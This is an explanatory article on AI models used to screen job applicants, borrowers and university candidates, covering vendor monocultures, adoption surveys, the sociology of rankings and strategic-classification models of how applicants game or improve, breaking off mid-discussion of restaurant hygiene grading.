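# How people and institutions adapt when AI assessments decide who gets hired, funded or admitted

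## AI as assessor in hiring, credit and admissions

An AI assessor is a computer model whose output decides, or strongly influences, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Lenders have relied on statistical scores for decades. Employers adopted automated tests based on games and recorded video during the 2010s, and from 2023 they began to try large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can read, write, score and rank documents. Universities have moved more slowly. Recruiters, loan officers and admissions tutors are also assessors and still do much of the work. The main difference between a model and a human assessor is that a single model can judge millions of applications for hundreds of organisations. The assessed are the people, firms and institutions being judged, and applicants are those among them who want a job, a loan or a place.

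### One application, step by step

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, follows a fictional effort to hire a senior engineer to work on search software. Before anyone applies, the company turns its job description into a list of compulsory and preferred criteria. When an application arrives, a program called a parser splits the document into fields for employers, dates, job titles, degrees and skills. Filters remove applicants who fail a compulsory criterion, such as the right to work in the country. A model then scores or ranks the remaining applications.

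Organisations then use the scores to select which applications a recruiter will open, in one of two ways. Some set a fixed threshold and pass everyone who scores above it, so an applicant's result depends only on that applicant. Others rank applicants and pass a set number, such as the top fifty, so the result also depends on who else applied that week.

A loan application follows the same path but needs less parsing, because the form and the credit file are already divided into fields. The model estimates the chance of default, and the lender's rules determine whether the loan is approved, declined or passed to a member of staff. In admissions, the documents are transcripts, forms and essays.

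Zhao and Wei stress that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. The parser may misread a scanned page or fail to recognise an unusual job title. Someone may have entered a preference as a compulsory criterion, or the software may treat a blank field as a "no". Even a good ranking model cannot help an applicant whose application never reaches it. The employer is unlikely to find out that the filter removed a strong applicant, though someone will probably notice at interview if it let a weak one through. An assessor in this position is a gatekeeper whose rejection is usually final, because few people look again at rejected cases.

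Employers accept AI assessment because they receive so many applications. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 positions whose applicants all took tests from one vendor. The average position drew 2,404 applications, which would take one person about 200 hours to read at five minutes each.

### Three kinds of assessor

The oldest kind is the credit score, which rests on a record of past outcomes. A lender collects old loans, notes which borrowers defaulted, and fits a formula that links what it knew at the time of application to what happened later. In the classic version the formula is a weighted sum:

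log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of default, each x is a fact about the borrower (missed payments, debt already owed, years since the first account) and each b is a weight that the statistician picks so that the formula fits the old loans as closely as possible. Newer systems replace the sum with more flexible machine-learning models, but they still estimate the chance of default from old loans. If a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it l, lending is profitable on average when p is below the threshold g / (g + l). A lender that earns £100 on a good loan and loses £900 on a bad one should therefore lend only when the chance of default is below 10%. A great advantage of this kind of assessor is that the lender can eventually check its predictions against what borrowers did, but only for the loans it made. It never learns whether the people it turned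 away would have repaid.

Employers rarely have such a record, so some vendors train on data from people who already hold the job. Pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each new applicant's game play between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, which still left about 1,400 applications for the typical position.

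Such a score measures how closely an applicant resembles the current staff. Job performance affects the score only through the employer's choice of which employees to supply as examples, and the comparison group contains no one who was hired and then failed. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to determine whether game play predicts good work. Video tests can work the same way, using features from recorded answers instead of games.

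An LLM can assess applicants without a record of past cases. The employer gives it a job description, some screening rules and a résumé, and asks for a judgment. The form of the request matters a good deal. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 job roles, with known differences in qualifications, and had four LLMs judge them in six ways: a yes or no, a grade, a numerical score, a criterion-by-criterion checklist, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of several. Numerical scores generally reflected the differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers. When the models compared two applicants, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one won. The models' stated reasons often didn't match their decisions. Roy and colleagues conclude that an employer has to test the whole system, including the prompt, the rules and the form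 of the answer, because knowing which LLM it uses is not enough.

The kinds of assessment also differ in what an applicant can do about the score. Most of a credit file consists of facts reported by banks and other companies, and changing them takes months of paying bills. Game-based tests are hard to prepare for when nobody outside the vendor knows which pattern of play scores well. An LLM mostly assesses text that the applicant wrote and can revise.

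### Where organisations use them at the end of 2026

Published figures for the share of employers using AI or algorithms in hiring range from under 4% to over 90%. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) appeared in an accounting trade magazine in July 2026, and Bommasani and colleagues repeat an earlier source's figure that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. For *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), AMOSA, a labour-market observatory run for a group of Swiss cantons, collected answers from 663 employers in November and December 2025. Thirteen percent used AI somewhere in recruiting, and 3.6% used it to screen or preselect applicants. The sample was not representative, so these percentages are not precise estimates.

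Much of the gap comes from what people count as using AI in recruiting. Nearly all the Swiss employers that used AI in recruiting used it to write job adverts, which doesn't involve assessing candidates. The pattern was similar in Germany, where 70% of the firms that used AI in recruiting used it to write adverts, according to the Randstad (2025) survey for the third quarter of 2025. In August 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom reported a representative telephone survey of 602 German firms in *Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI* (2026). The survey found that AI was still comparatively rare in personnel work of any sort, with 12% of firms using it to evaluate the performance of existing staff.

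British employers seem to have gone further. In a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022, according to the recruitment news site Onrec. But the summary of the CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited". A figure near 90% is hard to reconcile with any of these findings, unless it covers mainly large employers or counts all software that sorts applications.

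Counting employers understates how often applicants encounter AI, because large organisations use more AI and receive more applications. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives a rough idea of this effect for AI use in general. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among Swiss employers with 250 or more staff, just under a quarter used AI in recruiting. In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu.

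Official counts are scarcer for Asia, Africa and Latin America, though AI assessors are used outside the West too. Over half of the pymetrics applicants have no country on record. Among the rest, roughly 220,000 were in India and 68,000 in Australia, and all took their tests between December 2018 and December 2022.

Hiring managers more often describe software as advising them than as deciding for them. Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems to screen out* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé software. In the survey, 49% said they used tracking software to organise, rank and flag applications but personally reviewed most résumés, while over a third said the software screened some applications out entirely. This is weak evidence about AI, because tracking software is a broader category and the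 survey came from a vendor.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), mainly found that many of them were probably making automated decisions without meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal safeguards. Most had believed that their tools only supported human decisions, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes in its summary. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be used to estimate a national rate, but it does suggest that employers' own descriptions are a poor guide. A recruiter who opens only the applications near the top of a ranking uses it as advice about those, and may sincerely say so, but rejects everyone further down on the ranking alone. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20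 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (late November 2026) attributed the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering.

Lenders routinely use statistical scores, and small loans are often designed to be decided without human review. The Chinese online bank MYbank has long advertised small-business loans that take three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involved. In Kenya, M-Shwari has offered small loans by mobile phone since 2012, with limits that depend on the customer's record of phone and mobile-money use. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* cites Census Bureau figures for 3 May 2026 showing that 33.9% of US finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms. The finance and insurance figure covers every use of AI, from chatbots to fraud detection, so it is weak evidence of how many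 firms use AI in lending decisions. It also probably misses many lenders whose managers would not think of their older scoring formulas as AI.

Of the three fields, admissions has the fewest known cases of AI assessment. Many universities in China and India, among other countries, fill undergraduate places largely by exam marks, which leaves little for an AI model to assess. AI assessment has spread further where staff read essays and files. From 2013 until 2020, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model trained on its own past admission decisions to guide how closely reviewers read each graduate application. For applicants in the 2025–26 cycle, Virginia Tech replaced one of its two human essay readers with an AI model; a second person reads the essay if the human and the model differ by more than two points on a twelve-point scale. People still made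 the final decisions at both universities.

### How separate organisations come to share one assessor

Two unconnected companies can turn down the same person for the same reason if they bought the assessment from the same vendor. Credit has worked this way since long before machine learning, with American banks buying scores that one company's formula produces from the same few credit files. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 the testing company HireVue's clients included more than 60 of the 100 biggest American companies by revenue and eight of the ten biggest federal agencies.

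Employers that use the same vendor can also share its models or its data on applicants. The pymetrics data cover 156 employers, most of which had models trained on their own staff. But 42 of the models served more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company was automatically rejected at the next. Employers with different models still relied on much of the same evidence. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's stored results for any application in the following 330 days, so one poor performance could affect all of those applications.

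The second route is harder to see. Competing vendors may build their products on the same LLM, rented from one of a handful of developers, and applicants usually cannot tell. These vendors share less than two clients of one testing company do, because each writes its own instructions and chooses its own answer format. The experiments by Roy and colleagues show how much these choices can change the result.

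LLMs from different developers may make similar hiring choices. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten LLMs, each from a different provider, to pick one of two applicants for an interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The models agreed with each other much more after post-training. Bone and colleagues think this is largely because the models come to favor the same qualifications, such as skills and college subject, so some of the agreement may be about who is better suited to the job. An employer that switches to another developer's model may therefore not get an independent opinion, though the study tested fairly small open models, and the largest commercial ones could behave differently.

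Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms. When enough organisations share an assessor, its criteria can become a de facto standard, which applicants must meet in practice although no law requires it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the number of calls that call-centre staff finish is a fair sign of good work until their pay depends on it. Some will then hang up on callers with difficult problems.

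Applicant scores are also subject to what sociologists call reactivity, in which people change their behavior because they are being evaluated, and this can begin before an AI assessor is in use. AMOSA also surveyed 5,787 Swiss jobseekers in August and September 2025. Sixty-five percent had used AI in their search, five times the share of employers that used it in recruiting. Nearly half of those users said they did so to present themselves as the ideal candidate. Many jobseekers assumed that AI screening was already widespread, though fewer than one in 25 employers in the companion survey used it, so they may have been adapting to screening that most of their applications never went through.

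An applicant who expects to be assessed by an AI model can develop the skills it rewards or just learn to use the wording it rewards. A university or firm being assessed faces much the same choice.

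## The view that measuring people and institutions changes them

Sociologists who study measurement think this choice is less free than it looks, and their best evidence comes from American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked the schools since 1990. Many deans think the ranking is a poor guide to the quality of a legal education, yet they spend a lot of time trying to improve their school's position. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder tried to explain why in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and again in the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

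Espeland and Sauder studied reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behavior when they are measured. Researchers usually treat it as a nuisance that spoils their data. Reactivity includes gaming, improvement, and changes that are hard to classify as either, such as a shift in what a dean's job consists of. They argued that two mechanisms produce it, commensuration (turning qualities into numbers on a common scale) and self-fulfilling prophecy.

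### Commensuration

Commensuration means comparing different things on a common scale. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, take the definition from a 1998 article by Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, which made the practice a topic for sociologists. To rank law schools, a magazine first picks some qualities that it can count, such as the entry-test scores of new students, the share of graduates in work and the school's reputation in a survey. It then adds them up:

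S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here S is the school's score, each x is one of the qualities and each w is its weight. A credit score can have the same form, but its weights come from records of past loans. No such record exists for "quality of law school", so the magazine's editors choose the weights, and no later outcome can show that they chose badly. The weights also determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. If reputation counts twice as much as selectivity, a school can make up for one lost point of reputation with two points of selectivity. Espeland and Sauder, in *Rating the Rankings* (2009), see no good reason for such a ratio, but a school that cares about its rank has to plan around it.

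A ranking leaves out any quality that its formula has no variable for. Critics complained that the *U.S. News* law school rankings left out teaching evaluations and students' own experience of a school. *U.S. News* also used the same formula for every law school, including those whose mission was public service. According to the foreword *What Numbers Do*, once people have a number, they see differences of degree and not of kind. A school that set out to do something different then looks like a weaker version of the top-ranked school.

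Finally, the magazine sorts the scores. A school's rank is one plus the number of schools that scored higher, so a school can fall ten places in a year without getting worse. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about the research, Espeland calls this a major source of deans' anxiety. If a dean refuses on principle to use a tactic, the school still loses places when other schools use it.

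### Self-fulfilling prophecy

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. With school rankings, the belief is that schools a few places apart differ in quality. Espeland and Sauder report that a tenth of a point on a single criterion could change a school's overall rank or tier. The schools knew that such gaps were an artefact of the method, but applicants often took them seriously. Berman and Hirschman's book review, *The Sociology of Quantification* (2018), describes applicants who think their lives might go noticeably worse if they attend the school ranked 24th instead of the one ranked 21st. Suppose the strongest applicants then choose the higher-ranked school, employers recruit there and alumni give more. Within a few years that school does have better students and more money, so the original ranking seems correct.

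How far this goes depends on how strongly people react. Take two equally good schools that chance has separated by a small gap, and let r be the share of this year's gap that people's reactions carry over into next year's:

next year's gap = r × this year's gap + new chance variation

If r is 0.2, only 4% of the original lead is left after two years. If r is 0.9, 59% is left after five. If r is above 1, the lead grows. Espeland and Sauder don't use this simplified model, but their argument requires r to be fairly high. Otherwise small random differences won't become lasting ones, because next year's luck may favour the other school. Deans can say in interviews that they fear this process, and can describe cases of it, but researchers can't measure r from their answers.

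Espeland has since told Ossandón and colleagues that the original account understates how much numbers help create what they measure.

### What changed in the law schools

*Engines of Anxiety* draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with deans, other administrators and students. Rankings were new enough that long-serving staff could describe how their schools had worked before, though they may have remembered that time as better than it was. Some law schools refused to take part because they worried about the effects of being studied. The ranking covered the whole field, so there were no unaffected law schools to compare against. The study is good evidence that rankings changed how schools worked, but weaker evidence of how large each change was.

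Law schools also changed how they spent money. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures sent only to staff at other law schools, who might fill in the magazine's reputation survey. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read the ones they received. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores on the LSAT, the law school entry test, because the average score of new students counted towards the rank. The change in scholarships probably mattered more, because it affected who could afford to become a lawyer.

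Rankings changed people's work too. Careers staff told the researchers that they now spent much of their time tracking down the job status of every graduate, which left less time for advising students and contacting employers. Some felt torn when a student had a mediocre offer, because waiting might be better for the student, but a student who accepted would count as employed on the day the school reported its figures. Staff who failed to improve the figures could lose their jobs, and people who were good at managing numbers began to replace them.

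Some schools also gamed the ranking. Some moved admitted students with lower test scores into part-time or night programmes, which improved the schools' selectivity scores. Others encouraged faculty to take leave in spring, because the magazine's student-faculty ratio used autumn numbers. One college, not a law school, offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher if they donated $1, to raise the share of alumni who gave.

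The scholarships are hard to classify as either gaming or improvement. A school that uses them to attract students with high LSAT scores does enroll such students, so the number it reports is accurate, but its teaching is no better and there are no more good students overall. Tracking down every graduate arguably makes the employment figures more accurate. Much of the effort that rankings caused was similar, in that it produced accurate numbers but little education.

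Few people inside law schools thought the ranking had made their school better, but they were not neutral. The ranking had given applicants information that schools used to control, and Berman and Hirschman suggest that this loss of power is one reason law schools objected so strongly.

### Why deans could not ignore the ranking

Deans tried and failed to resist the rankings. Espeland's explanation is that they couldn't control who applied to law school or where those people chose to go. Applicants had the least power of anyone involved, but their choices affected the next ranking, so deans had to pay attention to whatever applicants paid attention to. "For your own survival, you have to respond to the rankings," one administrator told the researchers. Asked what "prestigious" meant, one law student answered *U.S. News*. Alumni, trustees and employers read the list too.

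Administrators said they would rather spend the brochure money on salaries, scholarships or lower fees, but a school that stopped mailing brochures alone risked its place in the ranking. If every school had stopped at once, none would have lost by it. Joint action was rare and didn't end the ranking. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to fill in the reputation survey and 19 elite liberal arts colleges promised not to use the rankings in their advertising, but *U.S. News* kept publishing its popular and profitable rankings. When Yale's and Harvard's law schools stopped cooperating in November 2022, the magazine went on ranking them from public data.

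Candidates for dean now expect to be asked what they will do for the school's rank. Sauder suspects that the conflict people described in the interviews has faded, because newer deans have never worked without rankings. If he is right, a study that began today would find less complaint about rankings but just as much adaptation to them.

### From a public ranking to a private AI score

An AI model's assessment of a job applicant differs from the law school ranking in most of the ways that mattered to the deans. *U.S. News* publishes a ranked list of schools once a year and explains its method. An AI score usually goes only to the employer, and the applicant often learns only that there will be no interview. The score concerns one person and one job, and it may come from a model that the vendor recently changed without telling anyone.

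Commensuration works just as well in private, because a model that gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1 puts them all on one scale whether or not they see their scores. An LLM can also use information that a formula has no field for, such as why someone left a job. But if the employer asks for a score, all of that still ends up in one number, and the applicant can't look up how much any part counted. Applicants compete with each other only when the employer takes a set number of them, and even then their rivals are strangers. They can't watch their rivals as deans watch theirs, so there is less reason to expect the same arms race.

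The self-fulfilling prophecy in the law schools did need publicity, because it worked through students, employers and donors who had read the rankings. Outsiders cannot react to a score that stays inside a recruitment system, but a similar effect could arise when results follow an applicant from one employer to the next, as they did at pymetrics. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Categories All the Way Down*, expect the effects of scoring to become more systematic and more serious as markets come to share their data, methods and tools.

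A prediction can also be self-fulfilling when no one knows about it, if the decision based on it changes the person's circumstances and those circumstances count in the next assessment. Most of the evidence for this comes from credit.

### What credit scores add

Fourcade and Healy (2013) argue in *Classification situations* that credit scores shape Americans' lives much as social class does, because lenders use them to decide who can borrow and at what price, and because insurers, landlords and employers have begun to use them too. FICO, one of the companies that produce the scores, says that lenders use its scores in 90% of US lending decisions. These companies keep their formulas secret, whereas the older sociology of official statistics dealt mainly with categories that states create and publish, such as those in a census.

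Their account includes benefits as well as harms. Before scoring, loan officers judged people partly by their looks, conversation and local gossip. In the 1970s US government bodies endorsed scores as a fairer method, and lenders who could estimate risk began to serve people they had previously refused, while charging them more. Lenders had first used scores to decide who could borrow, and came to use them to set the terms of each loan. This milder outcome doesn't carry over easily to hiring, since an employer with one vacancy can't offer it to every applicant on different terms.

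Credit scores can be self-fulfilling because they affect the terms on which people borrow. People with low scores who can't get an ordinary bank loan may turn to payday lenders, whose loans typically cost over 400% a year. Fourcade and Healy cite economists who found that this kind of borrowing traps people in debt and leads to more bankruptcies. A borrower whom the bank judged risky then becomes riskier, although nobody published the score. Berman and Hirschman cite a similar case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which a model predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, the prison keeps him longer, and the longer stay makes him more likely to reoffend.

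Something similar could happen in hiring. Repeated rejections can leave a gap in an applicant's résumé, and a later model may score the applicant lower because of it. A model trained on current staff could also reinforce its own selection patterns if the employer uses it to choose new staff and later retrains it on them. Both are plausible, but evidence from loans and prisons doesn't establish that they happen in hiring. Both would be self-fulfilling predictions, unlike a lender's predictions about the people it refused, which are never tested.

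People also adapt to formulas they can't see. FICO's credit-scoring formula is secret, but a whole industry teaches people how to raise their scores. Uber drivers meet online to work out how the company's algorithm allots pay. Many Swiss jobseekers expected AI screening, though few employers used it. Berman and Hirschman suggest that keeping a measure opaque may be the only way to quantify people without changing what they do, but this seems too strong. People react if they believe they are being measured and have some theory of what the measure rewards. Opacity makes that theory less accurate, which should mean less precise gaming of the sort that the student-faculty ratio allowed, and more effort spent on unfounded advice. Experiments are needed to show how much people change their behaviour when they learn that AI will assess them, because interviews and surveys can't.

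The comparison with credit is limited because American borrowers can check their reports and scores. They don't know the formula, but they can pay off a card and see what happens. Most rejected job applicants get no such feedback. If one tries a different résumé and hears nothing again, they can't tell whether the cause was a model, a recruiter or stronger applicants. Unannounced updates make learning even harder, since applicants may face a different model every month, on top of scores that change with their own behavior, as borrowers' scores do. Tactics soon go out of date, and an honest effort to learn a skill that the last model rewarded may also stop helping.

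Even where people can check their scores, some react much more than others. In a 2009 survey that Fourcade and Healy analysed, 56% of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained their credit report, compared with 18% of those below $25,000. Fourcade and Healy think a lack of information is only part of the reason. Many poorer people live from one payment to the next and have little room to manage a score, and some don't have a score at all.

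Some people stop applying because they expect to be rejected. In the United States, members of ethnic minorities were much more likely than others to avoid applying for credit for this reason. Unlike a law school, which can't leave its ranking, a person can give up on banks or on a kind of job. This response is easy to miss because people who never apply don't appear in the lender's or employer's data. It may be one of the larger effects of AI assessment on people who expect to fail, and it can happen even if the AI works poorly or isn't used at all.

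### Whether people can push back

Some scholars think this account overstates the power of numbers. Berman and Hirschman point out that organisations ignore many measures. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that a set of United Nations human rights indicators went unused, although officials had worked hard on them. Espeland and Sauder chose the *U.S. News* ranking because it had large effects, so law schools are probably an extreme case. Students choosing a doctoral programme may care more about a particular supervisor than about a few places in a ranking. A dean can also give another explanation for a fall in the ranking, for instance that the school chose to admit students who had few other chances.

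People can also use numbers for their own purposes. Mennicken and Espeland describe activists who produce rival statistics on prices and policing, and truck drivers who use data about their own work to dispute estimates of how long a task takes. The American gay rights movement used figures from Alfred Kinsey's 1940s surveys of sexual behaviour, which helped it present gay people as a minority with political claims.

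These are fair objections to the claim that measuring people always changes them, but they carry less weight against AI assessment. The UN indicators failed because nobody had to act on them, whereas a hiring score is normally tied to a decision. An employer that filters out everyone who scores below 0.5 doesn't need to persuade anyone that the score matters. Recruiters can overrule the model, and where they do so often, its score is only one factor among several, but the UK regulator's findings suggest that human involvement is often slight. Unlike a dean, who can explain a fall in rank to alumni, an applicant rejected by a filter has no one to explain a low score to.

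People also find it harder to contest a measure together when each gets a private result. Kinsey's figures were public and described a group that people could recognise themselves in. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, turned from credit to the far larger stores of personal data that companies now hold. Mennicken and Espeland conclude from this work that companies sort people into new categories that cut across the official ones and that nobody can specify in advance. People who don't know which category they are in, or who else is in it, will struggle to organise around it. The Uber drivers were able to organise because they knew they all worked under the same system and could compare their pay. Applicants could do the same if they knew they had taken the same vendor's test.

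Business schools give a better reason for doubt. About half a dozen prominent publications rank them, often with different results, and Espeland and Sauder found that business schools had more freedom than law schools. A school could build its reputation around the ranking that suited it, and a random drop in one ranking mattered less. Several independent AI assessors might weaken each other's influence in the same way, since an applicant who did badly with one could do well with the next. But job applicants can't choose which model an employer uses in the way that business schools can choose which ranking to advertise.

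## The view that applicants can be led to improve, not only to game

Sociologists who study measurement mostly ask how a measure changes the people being measured. Economists and computer scientists more often ask which measure the assessor should have chosen. They assume that applicants want to be accepted, have limited time and money, and will raise their chances in whatever way uses the least of them. On this view, applicants game a rule because gaming is easier than learning under that rule, and another rule might make learning the easier way to be accepted. The law schools fit this account fairly well, since glossy brochures were a cheaper way to seek a better reputation than better teaching. The two groups disagree mainly about how much a well-chosen rule could have helped.

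### Gaming as a calculation

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that models people who change their data in response to a scoring rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help a model predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number affects admission can buy books that nobody reads.

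Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. The assessor, whom they call Jury, publishes a rule. The applicant, called Contestant, sees the rule and decides whether to change anything. An applicant with features x picks the x′ that maximises

score(x′) − cost(x, x′)

where the cost is whatever it takes to move from x to x′. If the rule only accepts or rejects, a rejected applicant looks for the cheapest change that would lead to acceptance. The applicant makes that change if it costs less than acceptance is worth, and otherwise changes nothing.

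The assessor sets its rule first, so it can allow for gaming. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with more than 50 books will buy enough to clear it. If it sets the bar at 150, only families that started with more than 100 will clear it, so the school admits the children it wanted. But many of those families have to buy books they don't need. The method also works only if a place is worth the same number of books to every family, which is unlikely when some families have much more money than others.

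Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly the best possible rule when costs have a simple form, as they do with books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were wrong. They also proved that when costs are more complicated, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast algorithm can always find one.

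The approach is reasonable for filtering spam, but it has a larger limitation for hiring and admissions. It counts a decision as correct if it fits the applicant's original features, so it treats any change the applicant makes as a nuisance. It doesn't distinguish a student who learns algebra because the test covers it from a parent who buys books that go unread, which is an odd way to think about education.

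Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced that term in 2020 for predictions that inform decisions and so change the data they were meant to predict. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that they call a model performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. A stable model is not necessarily fair. For example, a law school ranking that began as noise could be stable if it came true because students believed it.

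### When a rule can make people learn

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a possibility that Hardt and colleagues left out, that applicants may respond to an assessment by improving. A job applicant can prepare for an interview by learning material that will help in the job, or by memorising answers found online. Both raise the applicant's chances, but the employer would much prefer the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can get applicants to put their effort where the assessor wants it.

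In their model, an applicant has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, such as a test mark. The assessor sees the features but not the actions, and combines the features into a score.

Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Say an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two marks count equally, the student studies, because an hour of study raises both marks and adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying raises only one mark and adds 1.5.

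Choosing the right weights doesn't always work. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on whether an applicant can get the same results by replacing the desired effort with less effort of other kinds. This student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match one hour of study, so the swap would take longer. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes and use the other 12 to raise the marks further. The teacher then couldn't get the student to study with any set of weights, or with any other rule under which better marks never lower the grade.

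They also proved that if any rule of that sort can produce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So a complicated AI model has no advantage over a plain formula in motivating people, as long as both use the same features. To do better, an LLM would need information that the formula lacks. Answers to follow-up questions might provide it, since they are harder to prepare without knowing the subject.

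The result depends on the strong assumptions that the assessor knows how much each kind of effort raises each feature, and that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by modelling people who don't fully understand the rule and who want a reasonable chance of passing instead of the highest possible score. Most job applicants are more like these people, and a rule that rewards study won't make them study if they believe it rewards keywords.

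People may also respond in ways that are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare model that counted a family's past use of public services, including food aid, as a sign of risk. Eubanks argues that such a model could lead families to avoid help they need.

### Study or polish

A small example shows how an AI writing tool can upset a rule that used to work. An employer scores each application as

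score = 0.7 × test + 0.3 × polish

where "test" is the result of a skills test and "polish" is how well the application is written. An hour of study adds 2 test points, which are worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points of score. An hour of editing adds 3 polish points, worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Applicants who want the highest score therefore study.

Now an AI writing tool raises the gain from an hour of editing to 12 polish points, worth 3.6. Applicants stop studying and edit instead, although the employer hasn't touched the rule. If w is the weight on the test, study pays better than editing only when

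2w > 12(1 − w)

which means that w must exceed 12/14, or about 0.86. Before the tool arrived, any weight above 0.6 was enough.

The employer could raise the test's weight to 0.9. An hour of study would then be worth 1.8 and an hour of editing 1.2, so applicants would go back to studying. But the employer would be largely ignoring how well people write, which is a loss if the job involves writing. A tool that helps people learn would reduce the weight required. If an AI tutor doubled the gain from an hour of study to 4 points, any weight above 0.75 would be enough.

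The example is exaggerated, because polish has a ceiling. Suppose an applicant has 20 spare hours and an application that scores 40 out of 100 for polish. Without the writing tool, the applicant spends all 20 hours studying. With it, the applicant reaches 100 after five hours of editing and studies for the other 15, so the tool reduces study by a quarter rather than ending it. But once most applicants reach 100, the employer can no longer use polish to tell them apart, as already happens with cover letters.

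Suppose applicants can also use an AI model during an online test, and gain 3 points for each hour they spend setting it up, while learning nothing. Forty minutes of setup then earns as many points as an hour of study, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition fails and no weight the employer chooses will get applicants to study again. The employer has to change what it measures, perhaps by supervising the test.

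### Restaurants, surgeons and polluters

The model shows what could happen under invented numbers. Researchers seeking evidence of how people respond to being rated have mostly studied organisations, because public ratings leave records of both the score and the quality being rated.

The best-known success story is from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card showing their latest hygiene inspection result. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years before the change, and cities within the county adopted the display rule at different times, which helped separate its effect from other trends. Jin and Leslie estimated that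 the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They found that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain the drop. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading in the years after the study, and officials often cited the 20% figure.

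Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had hoped to build on this finding for a trial in Seattle, but rejected it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Jin and Leslie had used hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions there were already falling from a peak. They also applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found nearly the same "effect".

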